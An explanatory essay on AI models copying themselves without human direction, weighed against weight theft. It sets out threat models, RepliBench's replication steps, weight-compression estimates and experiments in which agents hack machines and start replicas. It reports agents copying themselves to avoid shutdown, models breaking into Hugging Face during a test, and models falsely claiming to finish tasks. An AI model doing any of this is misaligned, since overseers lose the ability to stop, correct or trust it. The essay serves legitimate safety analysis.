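# Autonomous self-replication of AI models: why copying without human direction is judged more serious than theft

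## Copying a model: the parts, and who decides to copy

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The file can be copied exactly, and whoever has it can run the model. Weight theft means people taking the weights and running the model for their own use, and it resembles the theft of any other trade secret. A model might also copy itself. Many models now work as agents, which means that software turns their text output into actions, so they can type commands on a computer, read the results and continue a task over many steps. An agent with enough access could set up working copies of itself on new machines without a person directing the steps, which is called autonomous replication.

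*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, all identify self-replication as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios. In those scenarios, an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily stop it. Whether this makes autonomous replication more dangerous than theft depends partly on what a copy needs to run and who started the copying.

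### What a working copy needs

A weight file does nothing until a serving program loads it into memory and feeds it requests. For the model to act as well as answer, it also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. It needs instructions too, because a freshly started model sits idle until a request arrives. Air and colleagues therefore count the prompt, the text that sets the agent its task, among the things an agent must transfer, along with the weights and the harness. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a working definition that requires a "running, separated copy" with the same functionality as the original, one that would keep running if the original stopped.

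The model card for *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model from Moonshot AI, treats the weights, the serving programs and the harness as separate items. The harness is easy to swap. On one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 with the company's own harness and 73.7 with one that Anthropic makes for Claude. The harness is ordinary software, tiny compared with the weights, and several good ones are free to download.

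Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. But an agent that can run commands on the machine where its weight file is stored can copy that file and start a new instance, much as a system administrator would.

The size of a model's file depends on how many numbers, called parameters, it contains and how precisely each is stored. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. Engineers can compress that to four bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A small open-weight model with 14 billion parameters therefore takes up about 28 gigabytes, or 7 when compressed. Pan and colleagues note that models of this size run on personal computers. The mid-sized Qwen model that Air and colleagues used has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two H100s, data-centre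 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cloud companies rent out at $5–8 an hour for the pair. Smaller Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters need a single older chip at $1–2 an hour.

Developers of closed frontier models generally don't disclose their models' sizes, so the largest open-weight models are the best available guide to how large frontier models are. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model uses only about 104 billion of those parameters for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes, but all of them must be held in fast memory. Noqta (2026) estimates that this requires roughly 1.4 terabytes before any working space, enough to fill eighteen H100s, and quotes Moonshot's advice to run the model on 64 or more accelerators for serious use.

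Hintze infers from the size of current models that their covert spread would be easy to detect. That seems right for a model like Kimi K3, since few machines could host it and their owners would probably notice. The argument is much weaker for a model that takes up no more disk space than a video game, though models that small are usually less capable.

### Closed weights and open weights

The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini keep the weights of their leading models closed. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) contrasts closed models, which customers can use only through a paid API (an internet connection to the developer's service), with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

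When an agent runs on a closed model, its harness may be on a customer's laptop or a rented server, but every step it takes goes back to the developer's machines, where the weights are. The agent could copy its harness a thousand times, and every copy would still depend on the developer's service. Pan and colleagues say they tested mainly open models for this reason. If OpenAI shut down the server for its model o1, an agent built on o1 and any replica of that agent would stop together. The developer can also close an account or change the model for all users at once.

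A closed model is free of that switch only if its weights leave the developer's control. Thieves might take them, or the model might move them out itself, which is called self-exfiltration. Either way, the closed model then becomes, in practice, a downloaded one.

A model can also install a copy of a different model. Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, by giving them a Qwen model to install instead. They produced a working copy of Qwen. By Pan and colleagues' definition this is not self-replication, because the copy lacks the functionality of the system that made it. It may still matter in practice, because a strong closed model could launch a weaker open one that keeps spreading after the developer has cut off the strong one.

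A developer cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 for what TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as independent deployment, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without further help from Moonshot. The company could delete the download page, but not the copies already made. Willison reports that the licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could sue a firm that broke those terms, but a licence cannot stop the file from running.

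Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developers trained into it, such as refusing harmful requests, by training it further (fine-tuning). An agent built on an open-weight model also doesn't have to transfer its own copy of the weights to replicate. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded a new copy from Hugging Face, the public website where developers post models.

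### Self-copying programs before AI agents

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a self-copying machine must contain: a description of itself, a constructor that builds what the description specifies, and a copier that duplicates the description for the new machine. Hintze stresses that the machine uses the description twice, interpreting it once and copying it once. A model's weight file is used in roughly the same two ways, since a serving program runs it and a copy command duplicates it. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, the first program to spread over a network, to show that a running program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson altered it to copy itself as well. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson recalls that the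 operators of the other machines were collaborators and that Creeper could have reached at most 28 machines. But he saw a risk that a bug might leave such a program "repeatedly replicating and jumping from site to site" forever, so he wrote a second program, Reaper, to find and end copies of Creeper.

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the internet without permission. Within hours it had spread across the United States and infected hundreds or thousands of computers, according to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*. Morris had programmed it to copy itself about one time in seven even onto machines that already had it, and the repeated infections slowed many of them until they were useless. The next year, Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, defined a worm as a program that runs independently, uses its host's resources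 and can "propagate a complete working version of itself on to other machines". That definition would fit a replicating AI agent almost unchanged. In 2023, the group that is now METR named the AI version "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described it as four abilities: to make money, to turn money or other resources into computing power, to install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and to notice when a strategy fails and try another. They gave twelve easier tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, and the agents completed only the easiest. Less than three years later, Air and colleagues watched models copy themselves from machine to machine in a test network.

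### Four cases

Morris chose to release the worm but could not control where it went. An AI model can come to run on new machines in several ways, which differ in how much of the process a person decides.

| Case | What happens | Who wants the copies | Who chooses the machines and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | People take a model's weights and run them | The thieves | The thieves |
| Launched spread | A person starts an agent and tells it to spread | The person who started it | The agent |
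| Copying as a means | An agent with some other task copies itself because copies help with the task | No person | The agent |
| Copying for its own ends | An agent copies itself in pursuit of a goal that no person gave it | No person | The agent |

Copying as a means and copying for its own ends are fully "without human direction", because nobody asked for the copies or steers them. Theft still involves human direction, however much damage it does, because the thieves decide where the stolen model runs and can turn it off.

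In launched spread, a person supplies the goal but does not choose the route. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a single prompt, with no attack code and no information about the later targets, and completed three hops (steps from one machine to the next) without human help. The launcher may have a motive that investigators can trace or a demand that someone can meet. A careful launcher could also build in a limit, such as a date after which every copy shuts down. If there is no limit, or it fails, the launcher may have no more control over the copies than anyone else. Launched spread therefore counts as autonomous replication, which is defined by who directs the steps, even though a person wanted it to happen.

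METR (2024) uses a related term, "rogue", for replicating agents that no human or human organisation controls. The definition depends on who controls the agent now, regardless of its origin. On a natural reading, a launched agent becomes rogue when whoever launched it loses control of it, and from then on its history makes little difference to the people trying to stop it.

An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, so copying itself can be a sensible step towards an ordinary goal, even if it has no wish to live. In a test by Pan and colleagues, an agent busy with unrelated work came across signs that people meant to shut the system down, and in some runs it copied itself elsewhere so that the work could continue. In principle, this sort of copying stops when the task is done. Tomlinson pictured programs that would split off copies to process more data and terminate when the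 analysis was complete, and worried about a program that failed to detect that it had finished. An agent with a vague or open-ended task might never finish.

In the last case, no person set the goal. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, which can leave a model with tendencies its developers never intended. Here, "ends of its own" means only such tendencies and implies nothing about consciousness. An observer would often struggle to tell such an agent from one that copies itself as a means to complete an assigned task, because the file transfers look alike. If a person set the task, changing or withdrawing it might stop the copying, provided the copies still take instructions, but this remedy is unavailable when no person set the goal.

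### Capability and propensity

The four cases also require different things of the model. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Theft requires neither, because people do the copying. Launched spread requires a model that can replicate and follows instructions to do so, though a launcher who holds the weights can train away its refusals. Only the two cases without human direction require a model that is both able to copy itself and inclined to do so unasked.

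Researchers measure whether a model can copy itself separately from whether it would start doing so without human direction, and the results are easy to confuse. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to test what their agents could do, so when a model refused a step, a human overseer edited the refusal. The overseer changed "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model continued from there. A high score under those conditions is evidence that the model can spread when a person launches it, but leaves open whether it would ever start copying itself on its own.

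The threshold that Kinniment and colleagues set for autonomous replication and adaptation also doesn't require a model to be able to break out of its developer's systems. They left that ability out on purpose, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights leaked or someone stole them. The agent may then have its own weights from the start, and if a person launches the spread after a theft, the hardest part is already done.

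## What changes when no person directs the copying

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a capable model's weights, or the model moves itself from its developer's data centre to outside machines and the copies keep copying themselves. The model has the same abilities in both cases. People who consider self-directed copying more serious argue that a thief has interests that others can use to influence it and limits that slow the theft's effects, while a spreading population of copies might have neither.

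### Control and irreversibility

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an early version of this reasoning in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). He divides all models into those that are under their developer's control and those that aren't. A developer has control if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. A model under control can still cause harm through an accident or misuse, but once the developer notices, it can stop the model and limit further harm.

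Leike's rule of thumb is that the developer has control while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once it runs on someone else's, the developer has to contact their owners or administrators, who may be slow to answer or unwilling to help. Legal ownership of the model makes little difference. He also thinks escape is probably irreversible, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down.

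A model that can leave won't necessarily do so. While a model lacks the skill to leave, its developer can rely on that limit. Once it has the skill, much more depends on its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what the developer intends. Leike puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the model is aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt. Good behaviour when left alone may not be enough, since he also includes cases in which a person inside or outside the company instructs the model to leave.

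In this account, better security makes escape harder, so a model that still escapes must be more capable and can do more harm. Leike considered self-exfiltration the key ability to test for and gave less importance to replication skills, which matter only once a model is out. He also expected models to acquire replication skills more easily, because far more people could install a model on a new server than could break one out of a leading AI company.

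That ordering fits closed models, but Leike says that open models are already exfiltrated when their developers release them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman, reported that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Anyone can download models of that size, so the hard step in Leike's account has already happened for these models.

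Leike's points about control and irreversibility apply to theft as well. If a spy steals a developer's weights, the developer loses the same four powers over the stolen copy and has no better chance of getting every copy back. If autonomous replication is worse, it must be because thieves have those powers over the copy they stole, while possibly nobody has them over a model that replicates autonomously.

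### A thief compared with a self-copying model

Someone has to decide on each new use of a stolen model, and people hesitate, quarrel, run out of money and get caught. A replicating agent can move from one machine to the next without waiting for a person to decide. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Jacqui Muller, a computer science researcher quoted in *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026), was most worried that a model could find weaknesses, combine methods of attack and cross from one organisation to another "without a human directing each step". This difference from theft is shrinking because thieves can also hand the steps to an agent, though they can still stop it as long as they run it on their own machines.

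Governments can threaten, arrest or bargain with thieves because thieves are people. Rival states can be deterred too, because they have a lot to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter one another from dangerous AI projects because each could sabotage the other's data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An agent spread over thousands of strangers' computers has no data centre to sabotage, and no police force can arrest it. Someone might negotiate with one copy, but the others need not honour the deal.

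How much this matters depends on the thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five grades by resources and skill. The first grade is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third includes crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as priorities.

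The fact that a thief is human helps defenders against some thieves but hardly at all against others, because not all of them can be deterred. The threat of prison may well stop an employee, but it means little to an intelligence officer working from their own country, and sanctions don't reliably stop a state. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries, spends $400–800 million on cyber operations. Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on deterrence against terrorists either. They want governments and companies to keep advanced chips and model weights out of terrorists' hands.

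Thieves often have good reason to keep their copies few and hidden. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that selling public access to a stolen model would rarely pay, because the original developer has more hardware and could undercut the thief. A thief would also learn little from the weights about how to train the next model. There is more reason to steal an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research, or to train away a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development.

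A state that published the weights would share these advantages with its rivals and expose the theft. A developer can train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appears. Banerjee thinks a state would want to avoid the diplomatic consequences of discovery. The state could sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are close behind.

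The known leaks don't fit this pattern, because the weights ended up online. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. But public leaks are the only kind outsiders are sure to hear about. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

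An agent that copies itself to keep running has a different incentive from a thief. It has reason to keep making copies, because each one makes it harder for anyone to delete them all. It may still have reason to hide, because a copy that slows down someone's machine attracts attention.

Thieves also need people to find hardware, install the model and fix it when it breaks, and they need more people to run it at more sites. In autonomous replication, each copy does this work for the next. Ordinary worms do this too, but mostly on the kinds of machine their authors planned for. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. In their tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

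Hardware limits the spread of the largest models more than labour does. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, guesses that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, needs twenty or thirty B300s, which are expensive data-centre processors, so a copy would be hard to hide. Goedecke suggests that such a model could instead escape by getting itself released as an open-weight model, which people would willingly pay to run.

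Investigators can often guess what a thief wants. Banerjee's list of motives is short, and most of them suggest where a stolen model might turn up and what its holders will do with it. The aims of a self-copying agent can be harder to guess, because they may come from an ordinary task, a misread instruction or a tendency left over from training. Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that the science of misalignment, which studies why models act against their developers' intentions, is underdeveloped. Not knowing the aim makes it harder to prepare, but it doesn't by itself make the outcome worse, because the aim may be harmless. A terrorist group that steals a model to design a weapon has a clear aim, and that is worse than an agent copying itself to finish a spreadsheet.

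Uncontrolled spread could harm everyone, but theft can also harm people other than the model's owner. The owner's loss can be large. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the theft of the methods behind AI models. It treats this theft as a matter of national security as well as business, because stolen methods could save an adversary years of work and make dangerous abilities easier to acquire. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state endangers every state if it loses control of its AI, and threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control of a highly capable one.

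Theft still differs from undirected copying in that a thief can choose targets. A state that steals a model will normally spare its own hospitals and those of its allies, whereas copies that spread wherever they can get in may harm anyone with a networked computer, including whoever started them. The owner of a closed model also has a commercial reason to prevent both theft and self-exfiltration, as Leike points out, since either one gives away its intellectual property. Nobody has that incentive to contain an open-weight model, and the people its spread would harm had no say in its release.

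### The case for fearing thieves more

An escaped model has to find machines to run on, usually without attracting attention. A state that steals the same weights can load them in its own data centres, and it has engineers to run the model and a purpose in mind. RAND finds that unrestricted misuse is "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. The attacker also needs computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

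No one can recall the stolen copies either. Leike worried that the administrators of outside servers might be "unresponsive or uncooperative". A government that stole the model will be uncooperative, and it can keep backups beyond the reach of foreign courts. By contrast, most people whose computers were running a self-copying agent would want it gone. In this respect, a determined state may be harder to deal with than self-replicating copies, even though others can negotiate with it.

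Theft by a capable state is also hard to prevent. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They range from ordinary hacking to bribery and military takeover, and attackers have used the vast majority of them. RAND also described five levels of security, one for each grade of attacker. In 2024 no company could achieve the highest level, which would stop most priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes a purpose-built facility that would reach that level but would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

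Some of these protections would also help against a model that tries to take its own weights. Experts told RAND that insiders are a significant source of risk, and Leike thought self-exfiltration would become easier as more employees had direct access to the weights, because the model could try to persuade or trick one of those employees. Reducing the number of people with access makes both insider theft and self-exfiltration harder.

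In 2026, security experts who commented on Air and colleagues' replication experiment were also more worried about people. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the more realistic near-term concern was attackers using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. He thought self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems and heads innovation at a business school, described the replicating agent as "a worm with a planner attached".

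There are good reasons to interpret the results cautiously. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and pointed them at machines with deliberate flaws. Live Science notes that a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. It also cites a 2025 study which argued that the ability to make a copy matters far less than a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools.

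This is reasonable evidence that human criminals are the bigger problem for now. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because criminals rarely need stolen weights when they can rent or download a model. It also depends on the size of the largest models, since Watkins thought one as powerful as Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. Zhou and Freeman's later work concerns models small enough to avoid that obstacle, though each copy could probably do less.

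### Severity and expected harm

Watkins and Leike could both be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Leike is concerned with severity, which is how much harm an event does if it happens. Watkins's judgement about urgency is closer to expected harm, which is severity multiplied by the probability of the event. The two measures can rank the same events in opposite orders, as the following example shows using invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

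| Event | Probability in a year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Autonomous replication, now | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Autonomous replication, a few years later | 4% | 100 | 4 |

In this example, autonomous replication is ten times as severe as theft. At first, the probability of theft is 20% and the probability of replication is 1%, so theft has twice the expected harm. The two are equal when the probability of replication reaches 2%. At 4%, replication has twice the expected harm of theft, although neither event has become more severe.

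Someone who fully accepts the argument about severity can therefore still sensibly spend more on preventing theft. How long that remains sensible depends on how the probabilities of theft and self-replication change, which nobody knows. Theft and leaks are probably more likely today, since leading models had leaked by 2024, while Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. The difference in likelihood may be shrinking. In Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could already replicate from start to finish, and small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. But the probability of self-replication also depends on whether a person or the model itself starts the copying.

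The severity figure is also an average, and the harm from individual escapes may vary widely. Suppose that nineteen out of twenty escapes do no harm, because the copies crash or people quickly delete them, and that the twentieth does 2,000 units of harm. The average is still 100, but people could call the danger trivial or catastrophic depending on which escape they looked at. The argument from missing human control is mainly about the twentieth case, in which the copies survive and nobody can stop them, so a few harmless escapes would do little to refute it.

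### When the launcher loses control

A person who tells an agent to spread may later lose control of it. The threat of prison might deter that person before the launch, but afterwards they could be unable to stop the agent even if they were in custody and cooperating fully. For example, arresting Morris an hour after he released his worm would not have removed it from the machines it had already infected.

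Like theft, this case needs only a person who is willing to try, whatever the model's own tendencies. Once that person has lost control, it is almost as severe as replication that no person started. Theft can therefore also lead to uncontrolled spread. In the invented example, if one theft in twenty ended with the thieves launching copies that they couldn't stop, the expected harm of theft would rise by 1 unit (20% × 5% × 100), from 2 to 3. Conversely, as Leike notes, criminals might steal a model that had already escaped.

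Developers have already lost control of what agents did in their own tests, though no one has reported a loss of control over the models' weights. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, summarises OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can find and exploit software flaws. To measure what the models could do, it had relaxed some of the usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet, but the isolation failed. OpenAI had started the agents and set their task, but it had not planned an attack on Hugging Face.

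On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in its own tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. At least one incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. By Leike's rule of thumb, a developer still controls a model that runs on its own servers, but it can stop harm only after it notices something is wrong.

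Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to calling such agents rogue. Higgins argues that AI cannot take independent action, that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from breaking into outside servers, and that calling the agents rogue shifts responsibility away from the company. The point about responsibility is a good one. A company that launches an agent has an address, money and a reputation, so courts and regulators can press it to be more careful next time.

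If an open-weight agent spread across strangers' machines, a court could hold the person who launched it liable for every copy and still be unable to shut any of them down. That person could at least tell investigators what goal the agent had, which harness it used and where it started. If an agent began copying itself without being told to, there might be nobody who knew these things.

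## The steps a model must complete to copy itself

An agent that spreads without human help has to find a computer, get its files there, start them and keep them running. A failure at any of these steps stops the copying, so researchers can learn a good deal by testing each one separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2025 with *RepliBench*, a set of tests based on fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail. AISI started from the outcome, a model copying itself across the internet, and worked backward through what would have to happen first until it reached tasks small enough to test. It identified four main abilities that a model would need.

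| Step | What the agent starts with | What it must end up with | One of AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | A harness and an internet connection | Money or computing power for a new copy | Open an account with a cloud company |
| Obtaining weights | Some access to the system that stores the weights | The whole file, on a machine outside that system | Move weights to another server past security of varying strength |
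| Replicating onto new hardware | The files and a machine to put them on | A replica that runs and can act | Deploy copies across a network and check that a copy can do the same |
| Persistence | A running replica | A replica that keeps running and stays out of human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, which AISI ran in a sealed environment with simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. The best of the seven models it tested, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it. Allowing repeated attempts is realistic for some tasks, such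 as installing software, where an agent can keep retrying after a failure. But an agent that made ten clumsy attempts to smuggle weights past a security team would probably be caught.

The scores could also be too low, because models sometimes avoided tasks they might have been able to complete. Some claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or stopped early despite instructions not to. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical.

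AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer figures for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, because an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If each of the four steps independently had a 60% chance of success, an agent would complete all four about 13% of the time, though retries would raise that figure and an alert defender would lower it.

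AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a model with a perfect score might be unable to replicate itself, and might never try.

### Finding a machine to run on

An agent can pay for a machine or break into one. In AISI's tests, models did well at much of what paying requires. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

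The models failed completely at the identity check. Financial companies use such checks, known as Know Your Customer, to confirm that a new client is a real person. AISI's version required a photograph of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. Many models wrote a short program that drew a crude card, and others tried an image generator or both methods. AISI expected scores to improve substantially with the image generators released after its tests, so this failure is poor evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026.

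It was also never a complete barrier. AISI reasons that a model that fails any of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but this holds only if the model can't get around the task it fails. A human accomplice could pass the check for the model, and a model that breaks into someone else's machine doesn't need an account.

Models have become much better at breaking into computer systems. In late 2023, they completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and two years later they completed half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could finish tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. By May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. AISI also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks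 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Some machines an agent can enter are useless to it, because few internet-facing servers have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right hardware and that current open-weight models could reach and break into. They gave their agents the address of each target, so they didn't test this search.

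### Getting the weights out

Obtaining the weights is hard mainly for closed models, since an open model's weights are already public. AISI tested models against defences such as encrypted weights, and the models struggled once the defences became more realistic. AISI built those defences itself, so the result is only weak evidence of how well any particular company's defences would work.

For both kinds of model, the size of the file more often makes copying slow and conspicuous than impossible. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for a rented server, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take about 16 minutes to send and Kimi K3 about three and a half hours. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, Qwen would take 13 hours and Kimi K3 a week.

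Copying is more conspicuous in some places than in others. Air and colleagues point out that organisations working with AI routinely move files this large and start new model servers. So the machines best able to run a replica are often the ones where its arrival would look most normal.

A developer can monitor and limit the data that leaves its data centre, so a thief or an escaping model might have to send the weights slowly enough to avoid attention, which could take months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 and finish the transfer in days, though the model would need some retraining on arrival. The receiving machine would still need enough memory to run the model.

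### Setting up on the new machine

Once the files arrive, the agent must install any missing software and get the copy running. The first studies to report a complete copy focused on this step.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models at Fudan University in Shanghai. They told each model to make a running copy of itself on the machine it was using, then did not intervene. In ten trials each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B five times. Neither model refused in any trial, though the process sometimes took more than 30 rounds of planning and action.

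The failures show what was hard for models of that generation. In three of the Llama trials, the model lacked the knowledge to make a copy. For instance, it didn't account for the copy needing its own serving program, so it kept waiting for a replica that couldn't answer, or started a dummy server instead of the real one. In another failed trial, an agent couldn't get the new server to start and identified a conflict with the old server as a possible cause. It shut down the old server, which it was running on, and so ended its own run.

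In March 2025, Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 models, again with ten trials each, and 11 of them succeeded at least once. The two best, one from the French company Mistral and one from Alibaba, succeeded seven times, and a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded three times. This time the agent had to move its files into a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like another computer. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to identify what was missing. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, also tended to copy themselves more often (the correlation was 0.69, where 1 is perfect), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

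Google and OpenAI had tested their own models on related tasks and reported that the models could do only a few. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' harnesses failed to bring out the models' full abilities. That may be right, but the tests also differed. The companies asked their models to install small open models such as Mistral 7B, and some tasks involved obtaining resources, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The Fudan agents worked from a tidy folder that held their weights, code and server startup scripts.

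Many readers thought the Fudan group had overstated the importance of its results. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, one commenter called replication, as the study defined it, "just another programming task that is not especially difficult". Others observed that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, that the agent had ready-made scripts to run, and that it could copy itself only on a machine it had already been given. To spread like a virus, it would have to earn money or hack into other servers.

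The objection about access is correct, and it applies to the larger study too. The agent in that study had to log in to obtain its container, but its instructions included the address and passkey. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their definition of self-replication, which covers only a target device that the system "has access to". They showed that setting-up was no longer an obstacle for ordinary open-weight models by early 2025, and perhaps by mid-2024, when the oldest of the successful models came out, but the other obstacles remained.

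The other part of the objection is that the researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the success rates measure whether the models can do it, not how likely they are to do it without being told. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) likewise criticises earlier studies for testing mainly whether an agent can replicate and neglecting what might trigger replication.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

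In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying in a single task. They gave the agent no passkey. The agent ran on one machine, and a second machine ran a website with a security flaw that the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to take over the second machine and install a working model there. The researchers divided each run into eight milestones. The table shows the share of runs that reached each one, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

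| Milestone | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the website | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Obtained login details | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Logged in to the machine | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Gained full control of it | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Located the weights to copy | 97% | 100% | 97% | 56% |
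| Copied the weights across | 22% | 86% | 97% | 56% |
| Started the serving program | 11% | 70% | 94% | 33% |
| Got an answer from the replica | 6% | 16% | 81% | 33% |

Claude's final success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, entirely because newer models got better at the administrative work that follows the hacking. On targets this easy, that work was the harder part. Opus 4 took over the target machine in every run but then usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the server, but the model on it seldom answered. Opus 4.6 got past both problems.

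OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working replica, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, had the same success rate. But GPT-5.4 had only 36 runs and Qwen 48, so either true rate could plausibly be from the low twenties to the high forties, and the two may differ.

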